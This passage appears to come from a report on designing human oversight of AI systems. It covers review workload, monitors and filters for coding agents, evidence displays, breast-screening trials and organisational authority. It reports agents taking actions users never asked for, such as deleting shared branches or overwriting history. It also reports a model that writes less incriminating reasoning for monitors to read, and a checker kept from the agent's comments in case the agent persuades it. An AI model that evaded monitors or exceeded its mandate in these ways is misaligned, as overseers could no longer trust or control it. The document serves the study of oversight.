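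Planted errors can distort a reviewer's attention in other ways. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions and an employer plants 20 more, all of them wrong amounts. Half the errors the reviewer encounters are now planted wrong amounts, and these are the only ones she is certain to get feedback on. She will reasonably start checking amounts first. If most of the system's own errors concern the wrong person, she may become worse at finding them. The planted errors therefore need to cover the kinds of error that matter, not just those that are easy to make up.

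Planted errors must also look like the system's own mistakes. A reviewer who notices that they always arrive on the hour, or have slightly different formatting, can find all of them without examining any decisions. If she misses one, someone has to remove it before it takes effect. An airport can do this easily because the inserted threat exists only on the screen, but a planted error in a payment instruction could send money to a stranger.

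Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors for overseers of AI agents to catch, and suggest that an overseer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. If a reviewer's pay depends on finding planted errors, she has an incentive to look for those specifically. Planted errors can both keep an overseer alert and measure her catch rate, but the practice is more likely to help if nobody fears the result.

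### Answering for accuracy

In Skitka's experiments, people made fewer errors when they expected to answer for the result, but instructions to verify an automated aid's output made no difference. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) held students in a flight simulation accountable for different aspects of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than those accountable for something else or not at all.

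The effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. Many employers already hold reviewers accountable, but for the number of cases they finish. A radiologist with a quota of reports can expect her manager to talk to her if she falls behind, but probably not if she accepts a wrong output and nobody notices. A rule that she is "responsible for accuracy" won't change this unless somebody regularly checks her decisions and discusses them with her.

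The effect was measured in a short experiment with students who had nothing else at stake. Accountability is riskier in a real job. If the hospital blames radiologists only for missed bleeds, they can protect themselves by ordering a second scan whenever in doubt, which would give patients more unnecessary scans. Radiologists should therefore answer for false overrides as well. Holding people accountable for errors they lacked the time or information to catch would also be unfair, and would probably produce little more than careful paperwork.

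### Giving reasons before approving

In a paper published in August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues want agents to question the user at high-stakes moments, before the user approves an action. Their examples of these "reasoning probes" are "what evidence would change your mind?" and "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Kopalnia Wiedzy, a Polish science news site, presented the probes as the paper's central proposal and reported that users would have to name the reasons or assumptions behind an approval. In the paper, the probes are one item in a long list that also includes having users judge first, planted errors, breaks and the removal of output targets.

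Mitchell and colleagues based the proposal on earlier research and did not test it themselves. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. (Its lead researcher, Ahana Ghosh, is not Mitchell's co-author Avijit Ghosh.) In it, 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for a writing task. Before judging the draft, one group answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan, a second answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered none.

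The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both sets may have been ineffective or even harmful, which suggests adding one well-chosen question rather than a form with ten. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, though, so an organisation that picks questions by staff preference could pick the wrong ones.

A plan for a piece of writing is very different from a command that deletes a database. The participants had a whole plan to think about, whereas a developer may see dozens of commands an hour. If she has to write a reason for each, she will probably start reusing one that fits them all.

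Hussein Keke and colleagues draw on a theory of reasoning in which a person who notices a conflict may either set aside their first impression and consider alternatives or use careful thought to justify what they already believed. A request for reasons can produce either response. A user who has already decided to approve an action can easily explain why it is fine.

The wording and timing of the question may therefore matter more than simply asking it. "Why do you approve?" only invites a justification, whereas to answer "Which file would this delete, and where is the backup?" the user has to look something up, and a wrong answer shows that they haven't understood the command. This is a conjecture, but it fits the success of the questions about assumptions. An organisation should reserve such questions for a few irreversible actions and stop asking them if the answers become identical.

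### Short watches and changes of task

European Union law sets a limit similar to Bainbridge's half hour for effective monitoring. Airport screeners should normally view a continuous flow of cabin-baggage images for no more than 20 minutes, then spend at least ten minutes away from the images. If screeners only rested in those ten minutes, an airport would need three people for every two posts. In practice they can search bags or direct passengers, which gives them a change of task at little extra cost.

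*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month field study of a longer limit at an international airport. Twenty-two screeners inspected images for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. At low and average workloads, the share of threats detected stayed stable over the longer period. At high workloads, the screeners sped up and detected fewer threats as time went on. The researchers suggested that regulators consider extending the limit to 30 or 40 minutes.

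The study was small, but it ran for months in a workplace, so it is better evidence for employers than most experiments on the vigilance decrement. It implies that a fixed time limit solves only part of the problem. If an employer shortens the watch but lets the queue grow, haste may cause as many errors as rest prevents.

Breaks also can't fix checking that was poor from the start. Anthropic's testers, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

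Rotating between tasks may help more than resting, because people return to the screen after using other skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same work, which would combine a change of task with manual practice, though this combination is untested. Rotation is risky when a case takes hours to unfold, because the next person may not know what has already gone wrong. The outgoing overseer needs a few minutes to explain what worries her.

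### Oversight as a job

Remedies that depend on effort will not last if people find the work pointless. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had grading experience. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the grades an AI system had given to 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves, as the forcing designs require, and then comparing their grade with the AI's. They found that this defeated the purpose. "You still had to read everything," one psychologist said. Participants described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. Later they preferred to concentrate on unusual answers, very high and very low marks, or students who might fail because of a wrong mark. One participant who looked for unfairly failed students had a better experience than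 the others in the group, because the search had a purpose.

The participants then designed their own screens on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it led them back into grading everything. Across the four workshops, the designs also included reminders to take breaks, ways to sort the answers, and a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. Some participants wanted the AI to have a name and a face. The researchers caution that a humanlike AI may make overseers feel more connected to it but also increase their bias. Nobody built the screens or tested whether they helped people find wrong grades.

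*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) applied some of these ideas to a real job. The study followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Alongside their teaching, the tutors had to review at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and comment on how it had behaved. They could only review conversations afterwards and could not stop them.

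The tutors soon found the work repetitive. They didn't know whether their comments changed anything, and one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week nine, the researchers introduced a new version of the software with tools to:

- choose conversations by features such as length
- save a conversation for later
- share a conversation with other tutors
- send a message to a student
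- receive comments on their own reviews

The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments, so that it explained less and gave away less in its hints.

After the changes, tutors liked choosing which conversations to review and felt more of a community with one another. In questionnaires, all but one rated their sense of mastery higher than before, and that tutor's rating didn't change. But there were only eight people and no comparison group, so growing experience could account for part of the improvement.

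The work remained repetitive, and tutors were still unsure whether their comments mattered. All but one rated their connection to other people the same or lower, even though they praised the sharing tool. Faas and colleagues suggest that the tool may have made tutors more aware of what was missing. Tutors also rated the job somewhat less tolerable, perhaps because the end of term was busier.

Tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, about how the assistant should behave. One noticed that he had criticised something in one conversation that he wanted in another. Better software can show these disagreements, but the people in charge of the course have to decide what counts as an error. Otherwise, more active overseers will only produce more conflicting corrections.

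The study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so it can't show that a better job leads to better oversight. The most popular tool could even make oversight worse, because if tutors choose the conversations that interest them, errors in dull ones may go unread. To reduce this risk, an employer could let reviewers choose half their cases and draw the other half at random. The clearest lesson is to tell reviewers what happened to each correction, even if someone rejected it. This takes little effort. The lecturer had good reason to check the tutors' comments before letting them alter the assistant, but a reviewer who sees only one change in three months has little evidence that her work matters.

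### One reviewer's day

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to settle 1,200 household claims a day. A reviewer used to watch the decisions as they appeared, from nine to five with breaks, and could stop any payment. She had 405 minutes of working time, or about 20 seconds per claim. The insurer now holds all payments until the evening, so nobody has to watch continuously, and gives her the following day to review the decisions.

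| Time | What she does | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:15 | Reads what happened to the corrections she made the day before | Tutors wanted this; no evidence that it raises the catch rate |
| 9:15–9:35 | Decides 20 past claims, half of them with errors, and learns the answer after each | Laboratory searches; conjecture for insurance claims |
| 9:35–10:10 | Reviews the system's decisions at two minutes each, with an occasional planted error | Airport practice; weak evidence of benefit |
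| 10:10–10:50 | Decides 16 claims before she sees the system's decisions, then compares | Short experiments with mixed results |
| 10:50–11:05 | Takes a break | Field study of screeners, for limiting long watches under pressure |
| 11:05–11:40 | Reviews decisions | As before |
| 11:40–12:30 | Phones customers about disputed claims | Conjecture: a change of task and contact with the people affected |
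| 12:30–13:15 | Has lunch | |
| 13:15–14:00 | Decides 15 claims with the system switched off | Flight simulation; conjecture for long-term skill |
| 14:00–14:35 | Reviews decisions | As before |
| 14:35–14:50 | Takes a break | As before |
| 14:50–15:25 | Reviews decisions | As before |
| 15:25–15:55 | Approves the six largest payments, and names the main assumption behind each before deciding | One experiment on writing plans; conjecture for payments |
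| 15:55–16:35 | Discusses difficult claims with a second reviewer and asks a manager to settle disagreements about the rules | Tutors valued the contact and lacked a common standard; effect on errors unknown |
| 16:35–17:00 | Reports repeated faults and hands over unfinished cases | Conjecture |

No experiment has tested the whole timetable, and the task lengths are guesses. Live review sessions last 35 minutes because that is within the range the airport study suggested, but reading a claim differs from searching an X-ray image. If the insurer can't adopt everything, it could begin with the practice session and the manual work. Both have experimental support and can use past claims, so a mistake harms no customer.

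The timetable has a large drawback, because the reviewer now examines 107 live claims a day and never sees the other 1,093. If 2% of the system's decisions are wrong, it makes 24 errors a day, and 107 claims chosen at random would contain only about two of them. If she caught 14% of errors under the old arrangement, about the same share as Anthropic's testers, she found three or four a day. Even if she now catches 70% of the errors in the claims she examines, she will find fewer than two a day.

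For the reviewer to match her old result, the 107 claims would have to contain about five errors, a rate of 4.5%. The insurer therefore has to select claims at least twice as likely as average to be wrong. If it can't, more customers will receive the wrong decision, even though the reviewer has a better job and works more carefully.

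## Deciding what the overseer sees and what software filters first

The insurer's reviewer can examine only 107 of each day's 1,200 claims. How much harm she prevents depends on which claims reach her and what she can see when she opens one. If her screen shows only the system's decision and its reasons, she can judge whether the reasons support the decision but not whether they are true.

### Evidence from outside the system

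Suppose the agent that maintains a company's customer database reports merging 312 pairs of duplicate records without losing any customer's data. One pair belonged to a father and son with the same name and address. The agent mistook them for one person, so its report counts their records as duplicates too. The overseer couldn't find the mistake by reading the report, but she would see it at once if she compared the dates of birth in last night's backup.

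The agent's report in this example rests on the same false assumption that led it to merge the records, so the report is wrong even though the agent isn't hiding anything. An overseer therefore needs evidence that the system did not produce and can't change, such as a backup, the database's record of changes, the original scan or a phone call to the customer.

Gaube and colleagues list signs that can alert an overseer to a problem. Outputs may drift from their usual pattern, break a rule of the field or differ from a reliable outside benchmark. The system may also be working on cases unlike those in its training data. Such signs help little if they arrive late or if the overseer has to piece them together from several programs.

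Anthropic applied a similar principle to the software that checks its coding agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own comments, because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic also included the agent's comments and the output of its tools, the software did worse on a set of real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

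Leaving out information makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the check can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic tested software, not people, but a human overseer could also compare the request with the action before reading the agent's account of it.

Some developers also monitor the reasoning a model writes as it works. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that this was less useful for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, because Astra can better control its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

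### When explanations help and when they mislead

Developers often try to make a system easier to oversee by having it explain its answers, but experiments from 2021 to 2023 gave this approach limited support. In the 2021 experiment with photographs of meals, people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once still followed most of its wrong choices. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance. They can even increase it, because people may trust a system more when it explains its answers. Confident or humanlike wording has a similar effect.

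Later work in that period helped explain the mixed results. As *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises it, an explanation stops people from blindly accepting wrong advice only if it makes checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

Suppose an AI tool rejects an employee's expense claim because the hotel cost too much. If the explanation shows the receipt's total of £212 next to the company's limit of £180, a reviewer can check it in seconds and would notice if the tool had misread £112 as £212. If the explanation is a paragraph about the importance of reasonable spending, checking it takes longer than reading the receipt, and it sounds equally convincing whether the tool is right or wrong.

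Newer experiments also found small benefits. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made decisions about tutoring with an AI system's help. Explanations improved their accuracy modestly, most when the system gave its reasoning and highlighted the relevant text. In most conditions, though, people with the AI remained less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. They also took longer with its help.

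*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations alongside the evidence behind them. The study asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the system got wrong. For each claim, people could use the verdict or call for more research. Everyone could open two source documents in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

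| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| People who opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts could easily be due to chance. But people who got an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. That may have been sensible if one document was enough to settle the question. The explanation may also have partly replaced people's own checking, which would be dangerous with a system whose explanations are plausible but wrong.

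Putting the evidence in the same window seems to have encouraged people to open it. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on any of the linked sources only 22–28% of the time. In their own experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The researchers had also told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable, and had left out who published it. Some participants then treated statistics as a sign of quality, although unreliable documents can contain statistics too. An overseer should therefore see where each piece of evidence comes from.

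The experiment can't show how much the evidence improved people's decisions, because every group had it. Even with the documents one click away, people accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

### Four ways to show what an agent did

A person overseeing an AI agent has more to read than a fact-checker with two documents. Her organisation can show her the agent's full log, a summary written by the agent, a preview of what an action would change, or a list of claims with links to the evidence.

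| What she sees | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log of every step | The agent does not choose what to leave out | Often too long to read, and a crucial step looks like all the others |
| The agent's own summary | Quick to read | Repeats the agent's mistakes and may omit decisions it thought unimportant |
| Preview of an action's effects | Shows what is at stake before any harm occurs | Covers only direct effects, and may be out of date by the time the action runs |
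| Claims linked to evidence | Quick to read, and she can check any claim at its source | She has to follow the links, and nothing alerts her to a claim that is missing |

A preview is most useful when a short command can have large effects. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and tried to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A prompt that showed only the command would leave the user to work out which branches matched. A preview could list the 40 branches the command would delete and the colleagues who created them.

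Anthropic now gives its automated check some information of this kind, according to its August 2026 announcement. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the check receives information about the work at stake. It also looks up whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination, because an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak to a public one. Anthropic doesn't report how much this improves the check's decisions, but people presumably need the same facts. Software other than the agent should produce the preview, because a preview from the agent may repeat the agent's misunderstanding.

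### Linking claims to evidence

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to organise an agent's record so that a reader can trace each finding to its source. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, divide the record into pieces and keep each piece's original text and location. The rules then group the pieces by what the user asked, what the agent did and how it responded. An AI monitor reads the grouped pieces, picks out decisions that the user should verify and cites the evidence for each.

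One of their tests used 100 real coding sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did. The researchers cut off each record just before the objection and asked the monitor to find the decision that prompted it. With the raw record, three of the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest sessions, but only 42% of the longest. Organising the record raised the figure for the longest sessions by 11 percentage points. Across sessions of all lengths, each of the eight monitors improved by 3 to 12 points, but the best reached only 61%.

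A monitor could find the right evidence and still not understand it. In another experiment, the researchers changed how programs behaved in ways that the programs' existing tests did not detect. With organised evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1, but its score for understanding what the change did stayed at 0.60.

Sun and colleagues also tried the method on five research tasks based on problems that had occurred in autonomous agents' work. They built it into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with instructions on when to review the work and what to look for.

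| Task | What was wrong | What the review found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a model | The plan named two measures of success but gave neither priority | The gap in the plan | The user chose one |
| Rerun an experiment after a failure | The fallback code changed how each problem's random numbers were set | The change in the code | The agent restored the original settings |
| Raise a model's score | Material derived from the validation data, meant for checking the model, had entered its training | The origin of the added material | The agent kept the earlier version |
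| Test a connection to an outside service | The test passed by reusing stored responses | No live request in the records | The agent disclosed that the connection remained unverified |
| Compare two methods | The methods had unequal budgets for searching for a solution | The budgets in the search records | The agent disclosed that the better method might not explain the gain |

An overseer who looked only at results would probably have approved most of this work, because the connection test had passed and the scores had gone up. In each case, Codex disclosed the problem only with the added review.

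However, five selected cases can't show how often the method works. The review instructions may also account for much of the improvement, because they told Codex to look for problems of this kind. Codex was reviewing its own work, so its judgement wasn't independent, even though the evidence was independent of its summary. Most importantly, the monitors in the larger tests were all AI models, so nobody yet knows whether human overseers catch more errors with this kind of display.

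### Letting software look first

Better evidence makes each check more useful but doesn't reduce the number of checks. An organisation can reduce that number with a filter, software that screens every action and escalates suspicious ones to a person.

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 89% of the harmful actions, the same rate at which Anthropic's automated check blocked dangerous commands in its experiment. It also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless actions, a figure chosen for illustration. The reviewer gets 89 harmful actions and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 4% of her 2,087 cases are harmful. At two minutes per case, she needs about 70 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours to check all 100,000 actions.

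With the filter, she also comes across a harmful action about every 47 minutes instead of about every 33 hours, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But 11 harmful actions never reach her, so she can stop at most 89.

She may well stop fewer. If she recognises 60% of the harmful actions she reviews and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, she stops 53 harmful actions and 20 harmless ones. Letting the filter block everything it flagged would stop all 89 harmful actions, but also 1,998 harmless ones. The reviewer releases nearly all of the harmless actions but also lets 36 harmful ones through.

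Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. With these numbers, blocking everything is better if a harmful action does more than about 56 times as much damage as a wrongly blocked one, even before counting the reviewer's wages. A coding agent can usually try another way when software blocks a command, so a wrong block does little damage. If the software stops people's benefit payments, each wrong block may leave somebody without rent money, so the case for having a person decide is much stronger.

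### Setting the filter's sensitivity

A more sensitive filter catches more harm but gives people more to review. Anthropic's check has a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that re-examines only what the first flagged. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone too far. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the excessive ones. Adding the second stage cut wrong flags to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

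Applied to the 100,000 actions, those rates give very different workloads.

| Filter | Harmful actions missed | Cases for the reviewer | Share of cases that are harmful | Hours at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 11 | 2,087 | 4% | 70 |
| Anthropic's first stage alone | 7 | 8,585 | 1% | 286 |
| Both stages | 17 | 483 | 17% | 16 |

Using the first stage alone would escalate about ten more harmful actions than using both stages, but it would take 270 more hours of work. Spending 26 hours of checking on each additional harmful action might be reasonable if the action could destroy a company's records, but not for most actions. These estimates are rough because 52 cases are too few to measure a miss rate precisely. The result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

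Anthropic designed the check mainly to replace approval by a person. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way or asks the user for permission. After repeated blocks, the user has to approve actions manually again. If every block went to the user, wrongly blocking even 0.4% of actions would needlessly interrupt about a third of sessions with 100 screened actions. But a user may never learn what the agent tried to do, so somebody should review the blocked actions from time to time.

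### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared automated checks with manual approval in real use. Among the flagged sessions described earlier, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checks. Anthropic counted harm as serious if a model graded it at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. The gap persisted at every severity level it examined.

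These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and counting all sessions could reverse the conclusion. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each type, and the safety software flagged 100 of the manually approved sessions and 300 of those with automated checks. About six manually approved sessions would then contain serious harm, compared with about seven under automated checks. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its software flagged in each group, so readers can't rule out such a reversal.

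"Manual approval" also may not mean that a person looked at the harmful action. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules allow practically anything. The automated mode ignores such broad rules, so part of the difference may come from screening actions that manual users had chosen not to see.

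The sessions came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and the company was assessing its own product. Some biases could also favour manual approval, for instance because automated sessions can run longer without interruption, which gives an agent more opportunity to do harm. The comparison is a reason to test automated checks, but it doesn't establish how much harm they prevent.

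### A randomised test in breast screening

MASAI, the Swedish screening trial mentioned earlier, provides much stronger evidence about using software to direct people's attention. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI. In the other group, software scored the cancer risk of each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were about 7% of the total.

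*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's results on detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

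| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Using AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women, so interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are an important test of whether screening missed more of the dangerous ones. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This met the trial's standard for being no worse, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but it does not show that AI support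 reduces interval cancers.

Radiologists in the trial knew the risk score from the start but turned on the software's marks only at the end of their reading, so they could examine the image before the marks drew their attention to particular spots. Hernström and colleagues showed the score to try to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of the rest. Earlier research had warned of this change in judgement as a source of bias, but the researchers hoped it would reduce both missed cancers and false alarms.

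Radiologists also overruled the software often. They had instructions to recall every woman in the highest-risk 1% or so, unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of this group. Recalling all 655 women would have sent about 400 more for further tests.

At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial, so it does not support letting software clear low-risk scans by itself. The trial changed the number of readers, the scores and the marks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. It counted readings rather than hours, so the time saved would differ from 44% if some readings took longer. Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the results come from one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and that long-term outcomes remain unknown.

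### When most alerts are false

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding properly to alerts because most of them are false. In the worked example, about 22 of every 23 cases that reach the reviewer are harmless. After a week of this, she may start releasing flagged cases without looking at the evidence, which would waste the money the company spent on the filter.

Looking for common causes of false flags often helps more than telling the overseer to concentrate. Suppose half of the 1,998 false flags come from one routine program that copies files every night. A narrow exception for that program would remove 999 cases and raise the share of flagged cases that are harmful from 4% to 8%, without reducing sensitivity elsewhere. But an exception for every program that copies files would also let through an agent that copies customer records to the wrong place.

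Gaube and colleagues recommend prioritising alerts so that the overseer isn't overloaded. The company could put alerts about possible irreversible actions at the top of her queue and combine repeated alerts about the same event into one case. Each case should show why the filter flagged it and the evidence she needs to decide. If she sees only a red label and a score, she has to investigate from scratch or guess. Somebody also needs the authority to change the filter when she reports that a type of alert is nearly always wrong.

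### Errors that the filter shares with the system

A filter is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system it screens. Suppose the company adds a second filter that also catches 89% of harmful actions. About one of the 100 harmful actions gets past both filters if their mistakes are unrelated, but if they miss the same actions, 11 still get through and the money spent on the second filter is wasted.

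Anthropic's check seems to share at least one weakness with the agent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without mentioning that this could involve overwriting the project's history. If the agent overwrites the history and the check allows it, both have read too much into the request. Both are Claude models, which may make shared mistakes more likely, though Anthropic did not test this.

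Shared errors also make a filter look better than it is. The 52 excessive actions in Anthropic's test came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore left out actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest for the filter to catch.

Breast screening gives an idea of how large this problem can be. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial AI model. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 94%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figure was about 45% with both versions. A hospital that tested the update only on cancers its radiologists had found would see an improvement, but the update was no better at finding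 the cancers they had missed. Some interval cancers were probably not visible at screening, so no reader or software could have found them all.

An organisation can reduce the overlap by giving the filter different information from what the system receives, using a model from another developer, or adding fixed rules about amounts, destinations and permissions. It can also keep the human judgement separate from the software's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This worked better than two radiologists alone. It doesn't save work as MASAI did, because two people still read every image, but the software can't influence their first judgement.

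## Giving the overseer authority, time and skill

An overseer with good evidence of an error still has to act on it, and her employer largely decides whether she can. Suppose a radiologist sees that the head-CT tool fails on images from the new scanner. If only the head of IT can suspend the tool and he is on holiday, she can correct its errors on the scans she reads herself but not on the rest.

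### What an organisation has to grant

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only if they also give the overseer the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully. Employers often grant these in a policy but not in practice.

| What the overseer needs | How an employer grants it only on paper | A version she can use |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop or change the system | She may raise concerns with a committee that meets once a month | She can suspend the system for one type of case at once, and it stays off until somebody has found the cause |
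| Protected time for each case | The policy demands a full review, but her daily target leaves 20 seconds | Her manager counts hours of review instead of cases, and finds help when the queue grows |
| Someone who can fix the cause | She can write to a shared mailbox | A named engineer has to answer within the hour, and a deputy covers absences |
| Safety after a mistaken stop | The handbook promises "no blame", but her appraisal mentions the lost output | The department's budget bears the cost, and her appraisal leaves it out |

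Protected time is the most expensive of the three, because giving reviewers more minutes per case means employing more of them. Authority costs less, but organisations still withhold it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) gives an example. In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

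Overseers need protection when they stop a system by mistake, because even a careful overseer will often stop a system and find that nothing was wrong. Suppose that suspending an insurer's claims system for an hour costs £2,000, and that a real fault would cost customers £50,000 if nobody stopped it. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 4%. If the overseer stops the system ten times when the chance is 10%, she will find one real fault on average, so the stops will cost £20,000 and prevent £50,000 of harm. The other nine stops will look like mistakes, and if her manager reprimands her for them, she will learn to wait until she is almost certain.

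### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to a failed automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits this description. She was hit by a self-driving Uber test car whose safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so some of the blame on the driver was fair. But the board also found that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers paid attention. The company had earlier cut the staff in each test car from two people to one, leaving one person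 to watch a car that usually drove itself without trouble. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

An employer can create a moral crumple zone well before an accident by the way it describes a job. If the insurer's reviewer were "responsible for the accuracy of all automated claims decisions", she would answer for the 1,093 claims a day that she never opens. A manager can check for this by listing the power, information and time that go with each responsibility, and giving any responsibility that comes with none of them to someone else.

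Targets can do the same damage even if the job description is sound. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

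When changing a system's decision takes more paperwork than accepting it, a productivity target pressures reviewers to accept. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to check a claim and has a target of 30 claims an hour. Accepting the system's decision takes one click, but changing it requires a written justification that takes another eight minutes. If she accepts every decision, she meets her target. If she changes 5% of them, she averages 2.4 minutes per claim and finishes only 25 an hour. She looks slow to her manager only because she is correcting errors.

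The simplest remedy is to require the same short record whether the overseer agrees or disagrees with the system. The employer can then ask for a fuller explanation of a random sample of these decisions. When something goes wrong, the EDPS recommends looking for causes beyond the operator. If a controller misses a critical alert, for instance, investigators should ask why the system was producing more alerts than one person could handle.

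### How Polish job centres used their power to disagree

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. The software used a simple scoring formula, not AI, but the clerks had much the same task as someone who approves an AI system's decisions. A clerk interviewed the unemployed person and entered the answers, the software proposed a category, and the clerk could accept or change it.

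AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that about two-thirds of people went into the second category, which gave access to the widest range of help. About 30% went into the third, meant for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them in practice. If a clerk left somebody in the third category by mistake, that person could miss out on a training course or a subsidised job.

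Early statistics indicated that clerks changed the software's category in just under 1 in 100 cases. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the share at below 4%. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. The EDPS adds that clerks had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to change a category. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Clerks also had to justify a category only if it differed from the software's proposal.

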